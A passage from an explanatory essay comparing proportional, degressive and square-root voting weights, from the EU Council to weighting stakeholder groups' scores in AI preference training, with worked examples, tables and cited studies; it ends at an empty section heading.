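The best weights depend on the success rates, which themselves depend on the weights. Macé and Treibich (2012), in *Computing the optimal weights in a utilitarian model of apportionment*, therefore use an algorithm that improves the weights step by step, and they too find degressive weights for the European Parliament. Koriyama and colleagues published figures for the 27 member states of the time in a 2012 draft of their paper, treating each country as internally united. The table gives the draft's weights as shares of 751 seats.

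| | Exactly proportional | Best weights with log f | Best weights with −1/f | Seats under the Treaty of Lisbon | Success rate with −1/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 125.6 | 108.8 | 97.3 | 96 | 69.8% |
| Poland | 58.1 | 59.2 | 58.6 | 51 | 61.2% |
| Austria | 12.6 | 14.8 | 16.8 | 19 | 53.2% |
| Malta | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 6 | 50.2% |

With −1/f, Germany's weight almost matches its actual number of seats, but Malta's comes to less than one seat. The exponent implied by these weights rises from about 0.77 between Germany and Austria to about 0.96 between Austria and Malta, whereas for the Parliament's present seats it falls from 0.70 to 0.42. Small countries all succeed only slightly more than half the time, so a further success is worth nearly the same to each of their citizens, and the theorem's weights for these countries are almost proportional to population.

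The theorem therefore supports giving Germany fewer seats than its proportional share, but it provides little support for giving Malta six. Defending Malta's six seats requires a different argument, such as the plurality argument.

### Why a further success might be worth less

Koriyama and colleagues explain the diminishing value of success by comparing it to money. Suppose a person earns a dollar for each decision that goes their way, and each extra dollar matters less the more they have. Expected value then rises more and more slowly as their success rate increases. But this effect is small if the council's decisions are only a small part of a person's life. Someone with an income of $50,000 values the hundredth dollar from the council almost as much as the first. In that case v is nearly a straight line, and the best weights are nearly proportional.

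Some decisions may be worth more together than separately. Koriyama and colleagues credit a referee with the example of military sanctions that work only if the council approves them repeatedly. They suggest grouping such linked decisions into one theme and assuming diminishing value only across themes.

They also interpret v morally, as the rule designer's preference for equality. This avoids any assumption about how much people enjoy winning, but it gives someone who does not share that preference no reason to accept degressive weights. Laslier (2012), in *Why not proportional?*, reviews the arguments for both kinds of representation, calling the case for proportional weights "pure majoritarian" and both defences of diminishing value "utilitarian-egalitarian". On either defence, small groups deserve extra weight because their members lose more often, not because the groups are small.

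### Power means in AI training

A developer can build the same concern for people who do badly directly into the training objective, by replacing the weighted average of the group scores with a power mean:

training objective = (w_A × S_A^p + w_B × S_B^p + w_C × S_C^p + w_D × S_D^p)^(1/p)

The setting p is separate from the exponent that turns populations into weights. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary weighted average, and lower values of p make low scores count for more. As p approaches 0 the result becomes the product S_A^w_A × S_B^w_B × S_C^w_C × S_D^w_D, and as p approaches minus infinity it becomes the lowest score. All scores must be positive. The equivalent success rates in the four-group table are also power means, with population shares as weights and p equal to 1, 0, −1 and minus infinity.

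*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) traces this family of averages to axioms for combining the welfare of several groups. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) applies it to RLHF by breaking training into steps that each use only a weighted average, so developers can reuse existing methods. Its formula leaves both the weights and p open, while *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses a version that weights everyone being averaged equally. Applied to groups, that version combines equal group weights with extra concern for low scores.

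Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization*, use power means for a different purpose, choosing a short list of measurements that will serve several populations. In a study of Covid-19 in 43 US states, adjusting the mean improved predictions for the least-served states by up to 40 per cent with little change in average performance. They also calculate how much the power mean rises when one group's score rises slightly. This is the group's pull on training, and it is proportional to:

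pull of a group = w × S^(p − 1)

When p is below 1, a lower score gives a group a stronger pull. The formula for this pull matches the one in Koriyama and colleagues' theorem. If v(f) = −1/f, then v′(f) = f^(−2), so population × v′(f) is a group's pull in a power mean with proportional weights and p = −1. The theorem's degressive weights therefore result from caring more about people who succeed less often, and are not a separate reason to favour small groups.

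### Counting the same concern twice

Suppose group A gives a model a score of 0.8 and each of the other groups gives it 0.4. The table shows each group's share of the total influence.

| Weights | p | A | B and C, each | D | Pull of one member of D, relative to one member of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | 64.0% | 16.0% | 4.0% | 1 |
| Square-root | 1 | 44.4% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 4 |
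| Proportional | −1 | 30.8% | 30.8% | 7.7% | 4 |
| Square-root | −1 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 16 |

A power mean with proportional weights already gives a member of D four times the influence of a member of A, because the model serves D worse. Switching to square-root weights raises the ratio to sixteen, the same as equal group weights give with an ordinary average. If the developer chose square-root weights only because small groups tend to do badly, they have counted that reason twice.

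*Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026), a paper in welfare economics, treats population and disadvantage separately. Each group's weight equals its share of the population if the planner is indifferent to inequality; otherwise, worse-off groups get more than their share. *APPA* (2026) describes an RLHF method that keeps raising the weights of the groups whose preferences the model has served worst so far, whatever their size.

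The factor of four also depends on where the scores' zero point lies. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 1 to every reward fits people's choices equally well. But that would raise the scores from 0.8 and 0.4 to 1.8 and 1.4, and a member of D would then have only about 1.7 times the pull of a member of A. Xiong and Singh fix the zero point by assuming that a known baseline model earns the same average on every reward scale. Lyu and colleagues measure each population's improvement over its own baseline. A developer who uses a power mean must also choose a zero point, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of weights.

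Degressive weights and a power mean work against each other when the large group fares badly. If A scores 0.4 and the other groups score 0.8, a power mean with proportional weights and p = −1 gives a member of A four times the influence of a member of D. Square-root weights cancel this advantage completely. A developer could still defend them, but only on grounds other than welfare, such as a small group's claim to recognition as a community. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* likewise treats minority protection and the welfare of the worst-off group as separate goals that may call for different weights.

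Ding and colleagues tested both kinds of priority together when choosing which people's preferences to collect. They scored how accurately the training data represented each person. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the population raised that tenth's average score by 9 to 10 percentage points, but lowered the scores of the worst-represented people. Making the objective more sensitive to low scores then recovered 1.2 to 1.5 points for the worst-represented tenth, but lowered the chosen group's score. These differences almost disappeared after training. Across the four settings compared, the resulting models' ability to predict people's preferences varied by at most 0.13 points on each measure.

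Constitution designers have a better reason than AI developers to treat small size as a sign of disadvantage. They set weights for many future decisions without knowing who will lose each one, and in Koriyama and colleagues' model smaller countries never succeed more often than larger ones. A developer can measure each group's score and adjust the groups' weights as the scores change. Extra weight for small groups might still be a sensible precaution when a developer has too few of their ratings to tell how well the model serves them. A group can also do well on average while some of its members do badly, and neither a power mean of group scores nor degressive weights would help those members.

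## Whether a group casts one vote or contributes an average

Penrose's case for square-root weights depends on the bloc vote, not on small groups doing badly. A delegate backed by 51 per cent of a group's members casts the same vote as one backed by all of them, so the council's count leaves out the size of the majority. A group score in AI training is an average, so it changes with the size of the majority.

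In an earlier example, A's delegate carried a proposal that 51 per cent of A's members supported and everyone else opposed. Suppose people instead rate a model's answer 1 if they like it and −1 if they don't, and opinion splits the same way. A's average rating is then 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, and every other group's is −1. With proportional weights the training objective is 0.64 × 0.02 − 0.36, or about −0.35, so training steers the model away from an answer that only about a third of the people like.

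*Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations* (Kikuchi, 2022) gives formulas for how much bloc voting reduces the benefit of a council's decisions when there are many groups. Benefit is the number of people who get the outcome they prefer minus the number who don't. Suppose weights are proportional to population, groups form their opinions independently, and each group is equally likely to be divided in any proportion. If delegates split their votes as their members do, the council reproduces the popular vote. If they cast bloc votes, the expected benefit is about 13 per cent lower, and the side with more supporters loses one decision in six.

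Groups still cast bloc votes because each gains by doing so. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022) prove in *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* that a bloc vote is each group's best strategy whatever the others do. Yet if no group holds half of the weight, every group would do better under some other arrangement. All but two US states give their whole electoral vote to the statewide winner. In 2004, only 34.1 per cent of voters in Colorado supported a proposal to split the state's electors.

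When a developer calculates group scores from individual ratings, the groups can't choose to vote as blocs instead. If each group submitted its own reward model, it would have a similar incentive to give its majority's favourite answer the highest possible reward and every other answer the lowest, and doing so would turn the averages back into bloc votes.

### The weight that gives everyone equal influence

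Equal treatment here means that one person's change of mind has the same expected effect on the training objective in every group. Each group has N people and a weight w, both of which can differ between groups.

If the group contributes its average reward, a member who raises their own reward by one point raises the average by 1/N:

effect of one person = w / N

If a group contributes the average of its members' opinions, each member's influence is the group's weight, w, divided by its number of members, N. This is the same for everyone only if w is proportional to N. The training objective is then the average over all people, as if the groups did not exist. This holds however members' opinions are related.

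Now suppose the group contributes a majority verdict, which is 1 if most members prefer an answer and 0 otherwise. On Penrose's assumptions, one member's chance of deciding the verdict shrinks as 1/√N, so equal influence requires w to be proportional to √N.

A developer can also rescale the averages. The model produces several candidate outputs, and the developer works out the group's average reward for each, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation across the outputs. Every group's scores then have a spread of 1. Suppose that each member's rewards vary across outputs with a standard deviation of σ, independently of other members' rewards. Individual likes and dislikes mostly cancel out, so the group's average varies by only σ/√N. Dividing by this small number multiplies the average by √N/σ:

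effect of one person = w × (1 / N) × (√N / σ) = w / (σ√N)

The weight w must again be proportional to √N. With 64 million people in A and 4 million in D, A's average has a standard deviation of σ/8,000 and D's has one of σ/2,000. Rescaling therefore magnifies A's average four times as much as D's. Square-root weights multiply A's average by another factor of four relative to D's, so it counts sixteen times as much, which is the ratio of the two populations.

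Equal group weights on rescaled scores therefore have the same effect as square-root weights on ordinary averages, but only if members are independent. In that case, a developer who rescales each group's scores and adds them up has applied Penrose's weights, perhaps without knowing it. If members all think alike, the average varies as much in A as in D, so rescaling changes nothing and equal treatment requires proportional weights.

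The table shows the influence of one member of D relative to one member of A, with independent members.

| What the group contributes | Proportional weights | Square-root weights | Equal group weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Majority verdict | 1/4 | 1 | 4 |
| Average rescaled to unit spread | 1/4 | 1 | 4 |

*On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) derives square-root weights in another way. Delegates take positions on a line, such as possible tax rates, and each adopts the position of their group's median member. The medians of large groups lie closer to the overall centre, so a large group's delegate is more often the one in the middle who decides the outcome. This advantage grows with the square root of group size, so square-root weights are enough to make a group's influence proportional to its size. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016)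 points out that this result coincides with Penrose's, although very different effects produce them. Both results require group members to be independent of one another.

A reward model fitted to a group's choices behaves much like an average, though it is not exactly one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if 51 per cent of a group prefer one answer to another, the fitted gap between the two rewards is ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04. If 90 per cent prefer it, the gap is 2.2. The gap therefore reflects the size of the majority, and one member's effect on it is still inversely proportional to the group's size, N, which again calls for weights proportional to N. The fitted gap has a distortion of its own, because one member's change of mind moves it nearly three times as far in a group split 90 to 10 as in an equally large group split evenly.

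### Samples instead of whole populations

These formulas assume that every member takes part, but developers usually ask a sample. Suppose that they pick n people at random from a group of N. A given person then has an n/N chance of being asked. If the group contributes an average, the person's expected effect is (n/N) × (w/n), which is w/N as before. If it contributes a verdict or a rescaled average, the effect is proportional to (n/N) × (w/√n), so equal treatment requires:

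weight proportional to N / √n

When larger groups supply proportionately more raters, the weights are again proportional to the square root of population. But if the developer asks 400 people in each of the four groups, √n is the same for every group, where n is the number of raters, and the weights must be proportional to population. Equal-sized samples are a common way to make sure small groups have enough raters, and with them the argument for square-root weights no longer applies, even when each group casts a bloc vote.

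### Batches of answers and groups of people

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, rescales scores within a group, but its "group" is a batch of answers that the model generates to the same prompt, not a group of people. GRPO subtracts the batch's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. If a developer combines the stakeholder groups' scores into one total before applying GRPO, every group's contribution to that total is divided by the same number, so the groups' relative weights don't change.

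The order of rescaling and adding rewards matters. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) rescales each reward separately before adding them up, because otherwise the reward that varies most dominates. Its rewards measure different qualities of an answer, such as accuracy and readability. In the paper, training a Llama model with ordinary GRPO to translate English into readable Japanese raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and eventually it avoided writing in Japanese. With separate rescaling, it scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy.

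Applied to stakeholder groups, this method would produce the rescaled averages for which independence implies square-root weights. But that would be a poor reason to adopt it.

The spread of a group's average carries information, whereas the spread of a readability score depends partly on an arbitrary scale. When a group is divided, its average varies little because its members want different things. Rescaling the average hides this division, much as a bloc vote does.

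In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also rescale each reward separately before applying the weights. They warn that when one objective is much easier than another, the model tends to optimize the easier one whatever the weights are. The same could happen with a group that is easy to please.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) sorts users into clusters with similar tastes and rescales each reward against the past rewards of that user's cluster. It divides by the spread of individual rewards, which does not shrink as a cluster grows, so it introduces no square root of cluster size. A cluster's size still matters because larger clusters supply more training examples. A model trained this way picked a user's next film from four candidates correctly 65.77 per cent of the time, compared with 63.79 per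 cent under ordinary GRPO.

### Experiments with several groups

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared several ways of combining group scores in federated training, where each group keeps its data and sends only scores to a central server. The groups were countries, and the data came from 2,554 international survey questions. In one task, a small Gemma model predicted the share of people who would choose each option. Each country's score measured how closely the prediction matched the actual shares in that country, so a 51–49 split counted differently from a 90–10 split. In the other task, the model only ranked the options. Both splits give the same ranking, so a country's contribution was much closer to a majority verdict.

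The server combined the scores in four ways: the plain average, the lowest score, the highest score, and an adaptive rule that gave more weight to countries with low past scores. It rescaled only the combined reward, and none of the four methods used population.

The choice of rule hardly mattered in the prediction task. On one measure, where 0 is a perfect match, the average distance from the countries' opinions was 0.05 under three of the rules and 0.03 under the highest-score rule. The highest-score rule did slightly worse than the others for the worst-served country. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the countries' opinions on this survey may be relatively easy to reconcile.

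*APPA*, a later study by the same researchers, refined the adaptive rule and added a survey of American demographic groups. The next table gives results for the ranking tasks. Each cell shows the average score across groups, then the score of the worst-served group. Higher scores are better.

| Ranking task | Plain average | Lowest score only | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, 2025 study, Gemma | 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.61 / 0.45 |
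| Countries, later study, Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| US groups, later study, Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, later study, Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

At best, adaptive weights raised the worst-served country's score from 0.359 to 0.461, a gain of 28 per cent. But in the 2025 study, which used the same survey and the same kind of model, the plain average gave the worst-served country 0.47. The two studies therefore differ by as much as the gain, so details of the set-up may matter as much as the rule. Among the American groups, adaptive weights barely helped the worst-served group with Gemma, and with Llama the lowest-score rule helped that group more than adaptive weights did.

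The adaptive weights can also be extreme. Suppose that A's past and present scores are 0.8 and the other three groups' are 0.4. The formula in *APPA* then gives A less than 1 per cent of the total weight and B, C and D about 33 per cent each. Since A has sixteen times as many people as D, each member of D has about a thousand times the influence of a member of A. The weights even out as the other groups' scores catch up, but they never take group size into account.

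*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the weights before scoring anything. Its method, DECOMPR, trains a model to plan trips for several travellers with conflicting wishes, and gives more weight to those whose demands are harder to meet. In the paper's illustration, a traveller with four firm requirements and two preferences gets 67 per cent of the weight, and one with two preferences and no requirements gets 9 per cent. Each stakeholder contributes their satisfaction with the plan, without separate rescaling. Every stakeholder is one person, so the proportional, square-root and equal rules would all give the same weights.

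Fixing the weights made scores steadier for groups of eight travellers. When an AI judge chose the weights while scoring, rewording or reordering a plan changed its score, and the variance rose from 0.61 with two travellers to 0.96 with eight. It rose from 0.64 to 0.75 with DECOMPR's weights, and from 0.60 to 0.72 with equal weights. Training a model with DECOMPR raised its score for the travellers' overall satisfaction from 6.17 to 7.07 and its fairness score from 48.1 to 49.8. Training it instead with a judge that gave one overall score raised satisfaction to 6.50 but lowered fairness to 46.4.

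Zheng and colleagues did not train a model with equal weights, so the improvement may come from scoring each traveller separately rather than from the weights. Weighting by difficulty also rewards people for listing more requirements, a problem that weighting by headcount avoids.

### What "average over groups" means

The plain average in these federated experiments gives every group equal weight. The country survey includes both India and Australia, and India has about fifty times as many people, so each Australian counts about fifty times as much as each Indian. That may be defensible if countries are the proper units, but neither study argues for it. Srewa and colleagues describe the plain average as "balanced representation". Zhong and colleagues also weight groups equally, but they at least call this a normative choice.

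The word "majority" causes similar confusion. *APPA* criticises simple averaging for favouring majority groups, but simple averaging ignores group size, so a group cannot gain from being large. A large number of groups with similar opinions can dominate the average, even if few people belong to them. Dividing one group into three would triple its weight.

Ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons, is closer to counting people. Kim and colleagues explain that, without a limit on how far training may move the model, RLHF selects the winner of a Borda count. In a Borda count, each person gives an answer one point for every answer they rank below it, and the answer with the most points wins. Every rater's ranking counts the same, so if the raters are a representative sample, each group's weight is proportional to its size.

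Kim and colleagues also propose a method in which population determines how often each answer appears. It sorts people by their favourite answer, estimates from the pooled comparisons how large each camp could be, and guarantees each favourite a probability related to its camp's share. To be exactly proportional, a method would have to match the results of picking a person at random and giving their favourite answer. No method can do this from pairwise comparisons alone, because populations with different favourites can produce identical comparisons.

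### Other grounds for the square root

Penrose's argument for square-root weights concerns how members' opinions become a group's contribution, a step that comes before the final choice. If that contribution is an average, proportional weights make the final choice depend equally on everyone. This is true even if training always leads to the answer with the highest total, which a defender of square-root weights might compare to a council passing or rejecting a proposal.

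Permanent majorities are a more serious worry. Peters, in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, imagines that 60 per cent of raters dislike emojis and 40 per cent enjoy them. If a developer settles each prompt separately, the majority wins every time and the model never uses an emoji. Square-root weights would not solve this among the four groups, because B, C and D could then outvote A on every prompt.

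Peters suggests tracking each rater across prompts and favouring those who have seldom got their way. In the example, about 40 per cent of the prompts would then favour emojis. This protects minorities while giving each person an equal claim, so small groups need no extra weight. The method requires data that identify each rater, and Peters notes that it is unclear what proportionality should mean when ratings mix personal taste with judgments about whether an answer is correct. If 40 per cent of raters believed a false answer, the model should not give that answer on 40 per cent of prompts.

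Square-root weights can still be defended on other grounds. Someone may think that further success is worth less to people who already succeed often, that a small community deserves recognition as a community, or that extra weight is justified if it secures that community's agreement. These are arguments for counting people unequally. When each group contributes an average score, square-root weights give a member of D four times the influence of a member of A, and anyone defending the weights has to explain why D's members should have more. Penrose's derivation doesn't justify the difference, because its purpose was to make everyone's influence equal.

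The defender must also explain why the factor should be four. A developer who cannot decide between counting people and counting groups may choose an exponent of 0.5 because it lies halfway between 1 and 0. A base share of 12.5 points is equally a halfway point, because it gives the average of the proportional and equal weights, but it makes a member of D count about five times as much as a member of A.

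## How alike the members of a group are

Penrose's argument holds only if each group votes as a bloc and its members decide independently of one another. A recession, a sermon or a popular newspaper can push a whole group in one direction, and the margin between yes and no votes then grows much faster than the square root of the group's size.

### Three kinds of electorate

Kirsch's collective bias model describes that push with a single number. Before each vote, the model draws a probability u at random for the group, and every member then votes yes with that probability, independently of the others. For a proposal that offends the group's religion, u might be 0.1. Values above and below one half are equally likely, so the model doesn't favour yes or no overall.

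Grimmett works out three cases. In the independent case, u is always one half, as in Penrose's coin toss. In the uniform case, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In the polarised case, u is either one third or two thirds, so the group always leans clearly one way. The table applies the model to groups of 101 and 1,001 people.

| | One member decides the vote, 101 people | One member decides the vote, 1,001 people | Average margin, 101 people | Average margin, 1,001 people |
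|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8.0% | 2.5% | 8 | 25 |
| Uniform | 1.0% | 0.1% | 51 | 501 |
| Polarised | 0.02% | less than 1 in 10²⁷ | 34 | 334 |

In the independent case, a tenfold increase in group size divides each member's chance of deciding the vote by about three and multiplies the margin by the same factor, so both of Penrose's arguments give square-root weights. In the uniform case, the chance falls tenfold and the margin grows tenfold, so both arguments give proportional weights.

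The two aims require different weights in the polarised case. The margin still grows in proportion to the group's size, but a tie becomes practically impossible. To give members of both groups the same chance of changing the outcome, the larger group's delegate would need about 10²³ times as much power as the smaller group's. No council could arrange that, so equal influence in Penrose's sense is unattainable for such electorates. Keeping the council close to the popular vote is still feasible and requires proportional weights.

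Kirsch's rule weights each group by the expected margin between yes and no votes among its members. Weights should therefore grow with the square root of population if agreement between members fades as groups get larger, and in proportion to population if some of it persists. Grimmett considers the assumptions behind the square root "over-perfectionist" for the EU Council, but he proposes no replacement.

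### Opinions that cross group borders

In these models each group's push is independent of every other group's. Kirsch and Toth add a push that all groups share, such as a continent-wide recession, to the one that is peculiar to each group. The weights that keep the council closest to the popular vote then take the form:

weight = base share + constant × group's share of the people

The US Electoral College has the same form, and Kirsch and Toth know of no earlier theoretical justification for it. The base share appears because each delegate's vote is also evidence about opinion in other groups. If a common influence acts on all the groups, a small group's yes vote is nearly as strong evidence of the direction of that influence as a large group's. Small groups get extra weight because of this evidence, rather than to protect them.

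Kirsch and Toth (2021), in *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters*, get a different result from a model borrowed from the physics of magnets. Voters tend to align with one another, within and across groups, and a single number sets how strongly. As long as it stays below a threshold, which is 0.25 for four groups, margins still grow with the square root of population, and the best weights are:

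weight = C₁ × √(group's share of the people) + C₂ × (sum of these square roots over all groups)

The second term is the same for every group. With a strength of 0.2, C₁ is 0.4 and C₂ is 0.067, and any two delegates vote the same way two thirds of the time. The four groups then get 36.7, 23.3, 23.3 and 16.7 per cent of the weight. With no influence between voters, C₂ is zero and the formula gives ordinary square-root weights.

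Shared influences can justify giving small groups even more weight than the square root does, but only if individual voters are almost independent. In this example, if A has 64 million people, the correlation between two of its members is about one in 64 million. The square-root term remains because, in the model, each voter's influence on any other voter shrinks as groups grow.

Above the threshold, voters in a large population all lean the same way. The delegates are then almost always unanimous, so any positive weights work equally well.

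If D's voters tend to oppose everyone else's, and the influence is about as strong as in the example, the formula gives D a negative weight, so a yes from D counts as a no. This would make statistical sense, since D's vote would predict the opposite opinion in the other groups, but it would fail as a voting rule because D's delegate could misreport what D wants.

### Where the square root turns into a straight line

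A group can also lie between full independence and strong agreement. Suppose that its members score a model's candidate outputs, and that each score is the sum of a part that all members share and a part of the member's own. Across the outputs, the shared part has variance t and the personal part has variance s. Averaging over N members leaves the shared part as it is and shrinks the personal part:

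variance of the group's average = t + s/N

If the developer rescales this average to unit spread, a member's effect on the training objective is:

effect of one person = w × (1/N) / √(t + s/N) = w / √(tN² + sN)

For this to be the same in every group, the weights must satisfy:

weight proportional to √(tN² + sN)

The terms sN and tN² are equal when N = s/t. In smaller groups sN is larger, and the weight grows roughly with the square root of N. In larger groups tN² is larger, and the weight grows roughly in proportion to N.

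The intraclass correlation is t/(t + s), the share of all variation that members of the same group have in common. If it is 1 per cent, s is 99 times t, so the crossover comes at a group size of 99 people. The exponent there is 0.75, halfway between the square-root rule (0.5) and the proportional rule (1), and it reaches about 0.95 at 990 people.

The next table gives the four groups' weights at an intraclass correlation of 1 per cent.

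| People in all four groups | A | B and C, each | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.1% | 20.6% | 9.7% |
| 1,000 | 58.8% | 17.4% | 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 63.3% | 16.2% | 4.4% |
| 100 million | 64.0% | 16.0% | 4.0% |

Square-root weights would be roughly right for a club of a hundred people. In a small town they would already be badly wrong.

The formula only undoes the rescaling, because it multiplies each group's population by the standard deviation that the developer divided by. A developer who does not rescale the averages gets equal influence from proportional weights, whatever t and s are. Real groups also differ in how united they are, so the right weights for rescaled averages depend on each group's cohesion as well as its size, and no power of population will reproduce them.

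Bloc votes follow the same formula under one condition. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, derive a voter's chance of deciding a group's vote when results follow a bell curve centred on a tie:

chance of deciding proportional to 1 / (N × standard deviation of the group's result)

Replacing the standard deviation with √(t + s/N) gives the same weights as before, except for Grimmett's polarised electorate, because its results never cluster around a tie.

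A nearly identical formula applies to the delegates in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, who take the position of their country's median citizen on a scale. If each citizen's position is the sum of a national component and a personal one, both components follow bell curves, and there are many countries, the weights that equalise influence are √(tN² + (π/2)sN). The extra factor of π/2, about 1.6, appears because a median varies more from sample to sample than an average does.

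The paper also simulates a council of the 27 countries then in the EU. The variance between countries never exceeds about 0.001 per cent of the variance within them, but even within that range a rule based on population itself replaces the square root.

*Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* recommends choosing weights so that each delegate's voting power, measured by the Shapley–Shubik index, is proportional to the number of people represented. The weights themselves need not be proportional to population. When groups are large, a little agreement within each group is enough to justify the rule, for quotas above one half as well as for simple majorities.

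Among the four groups, proportional weights with a simple majority would give A all the power instead of 64 per cent. With a quota of 70 votes out of 100, A needs either B or C, and the shares of power become 66.7, 16.7, 16.7 and zero. These are close to the groups' shares of the population, except that D has no power. A council of four has too few possible distributions of power to do much better.

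### Are results closer in large electorates?

Election results can show how much voters' opinions move together. If people vote independently, the winner's lead, as a percentage of the votes, should shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the electorate. It would typically be about a tenth of a percentage point in an electorate of a million. The lead should hardly depend on size if whole electorates swing together.

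Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the square-root law on state results in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve in which the winner's lead, as a share of the vote, is proportional to the number of voters raised to some power. The law predicts a power of −0.5, and a lead unrelated to size would give 0. The best fit was −0.16, with a standard error of 0.03. On that curve, a state with 16 times as many voters has a lead about 36 per cent smaller, whereas the law predicts 75 per cent.

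They found the same pattern in elections to both chambers of US state legislatures, to the US House of Representatives between 1896 and 1992, to the US Senate, and in European national elections between 1950 and 1998. In every data set the fitted power was closer to 0 than to −0.5. Exact ties are too rare to count directly. According to the earlier paper, about 20,000 contested House elections in a century produced no ties, although about 500 were decided by fewer than 1,000 votes.

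To see what the law was missing, Gelman and colleagues took presidential results by congressional district, shifted each year's figures so that the national vote was tied, and grouped the districts at random into imaginary states. The fitted power for these states was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that the law predicts.

The people within each district still resembled one another, so square-root weights can be justified without independent individuals, as long as larger states contain proportionately more independent districts, like the same-size blocks in Barberà and Jackson's model. Real states don't meet this condition because a swing in opinion affects all their districts at once.

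The size of these swings gives a rough intraclass correlation for voters. For a simulation of the 2000 presidential election, Gelman and colleagues estimated that vote shares shift from one election to the next with standard deviations of 6 percentage points nationally, 2 by region and 4 by state. Together these give a state's swing a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. A single vote, counted as 0 or 100, has a standard deviation of 50 points, so the shared part is about 2.2 per cent of the variance and the crossover comes at around 44 voters. Without the national swing, which all states share, the crossover comes at around 124 voters, still far fewer than even Wyoming has.

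The data do not support exactly proportional weights either. A power of −0.16 means that a voter's chance of deciding a state's result falls as the electorate to the power 0.84, so equal influence would require weights equal to the electorate raised to that power. Proportional weights would give a member of A about 1.6 times the influence of a member of D. Square-root weights would be further off in the other direction, giving a member of D about 2.6 times the influence of a member of A.

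Gelman and colleagues suggest an exponent of roughly 0.9 based on all their data, which would give the four groups 60.4, 17.3, 17.3 and 5.0 per cent. They hesitate to recommend it because proportional weights are nearly the same and much easier to explain.

The crossover formula cannot account for an exponent that stays at 0.84 or 0.9, because the formula's exponent approaches 1 in any large group. The 2002 paper fits this better with a model that arranges voters in a tree of nested communities, such as states, counties and neighbourhoods. Each community usually leans the same way as the larger one that contains it, but sometimes leans the opposite way. If these reversals are rare enough, results get closer as electorates grow, but more slowly than the square-root law predicts, and the exponent can settle anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The model cannot match both the exponent and the size of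 the leads in real elections, and according to the paper, it should not be taken too seriously as a description of voters even if it could.

All this evidence comes from contests between parties or candidates. People might split differently on single policies, so the estimates are a less certain guide to a council that votes on one proposal at a time. But square-root weights would be right for such a council only if its policy questions were almost free of the common influences found in every kind of election studied.

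### Judging a constitution without knowing opinions

Defenders of Penrose's measure object that a constitution should not depend on how people happen to vote. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) make this case in *The voting power approach*, though they are answering another critic, Max Albert, and not the electoral tests. They want to measure the power that voters get from the voting rule alone, behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides everyone's interests, their alliances and the content of the proposals. They argue that someone who knows none of this should treat every possible division of the voters into yes and no camps as equally likely.

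Albert had replied that ignorance could just as well mean treating every possible number of yes votes as equally likely. That is Grimmett's uniform case, and it leads to proportional weights. Felsenthal and Machover answer with an example of 20 voters, who can all vote yes in only one way but can split evenly in 184,756 ways. They say that a person who knew nothing about the voters would not bet on both results at the same odds.

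If every combination of yes and no votes among 20 voters is equally likely, then after 19 yes votes the last voter is still as likely to vote no as yes. This assumption rules out any common cause behind the first 19 votes, which is a strong claim about people we supposedly know nothing about. If instead every total number of yes votes from 0 to 20 is equally likely, the chance that the last voter also votes yes is 20 in 21.

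Gelman and colleagues accept that voting rules should ignore passing political circumstances. Equalising each American's actual chance of deciding the 2000 election would have meant moving electoral votes from New Mexico, where the result was very close, to Massachusetts, where it wasn't. The weights might have had to change again at the next election.

But designers of a constitution can treat all voters alike without assuming that all combinations of votes are equally likely. They can ignore which way a region leans and still account for the tendency of voters in the same region to vote alike.

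*Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* adds a good argument against assuming that voters are independent. If voters were interchangeable, nobody could object to redrawing the borders so that every group had the same population, and the groups would not need different weights. People do object, because the members of a group have something in common. The square-root rule assumes independence, so it leaves out much of the reason for having groups.

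Ingham and Kolodny point out that a measure of this kind does not distinguish members of a persistent minority from anyone else. The Penrose measure would give the same power to someone who loses every vote on language rights as to a neighbour who wins them all. Anyone who favours extra weight for small groups because they keep losing needs to know who keeps losing, but the veil in this defence of the square root hides that information.

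*On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* is compatible with a compromise in which the weights depend on the subject. Square-root weights might suit competition policy, if opinion divides along similar lines in every country, and population-based weights might suit fisheries, where some countries are islands and others have no coast. However, countries would then argue over which subject a proposal belonged to.

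### How much raters of AI answers agree

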